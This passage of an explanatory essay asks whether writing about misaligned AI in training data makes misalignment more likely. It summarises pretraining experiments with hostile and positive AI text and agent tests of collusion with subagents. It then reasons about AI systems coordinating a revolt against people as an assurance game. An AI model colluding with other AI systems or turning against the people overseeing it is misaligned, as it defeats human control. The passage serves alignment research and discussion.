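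*Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes from Hu and colleagues' experiment that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those outcomes more likely. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that this usually happens only when the text is extremely prominent in training and little later training counteracts it. It calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean". The group has an interest in the answer because it publishes stories like *AI 2027*, but the experiments mostly support its view. Tice and colleagues added more than five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of hostile text, and even that had little effect.

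Keeping such descriptions private would also make it harder for people to prepare. Adding stories about good AI is a better option for developers, since it gave Tice and colleagues much larger improvements than removing discussion of AI did.

These experiments mainly measured whether a single model misbehaves, which is only part of what a bloc would require. OpenAI's agent tests included one on collusion with subagents, in which the version trained on text about good AI did best, but no team trained models on stories chosen for showing AI systems uniting. Such stories might matter even if they didn't change what any AI system wanted. As in an assurance game, an AI system's decision whether to join a revolt would depend on what it expected the others to do. Models from rival companies learn from many of the same books and websites. If those texts led each model to expect the others to turn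 against people, joining them would seem less risky. The same texts also include many loyal robots, as well as rebellions that fail because one of the machines warns the humans.
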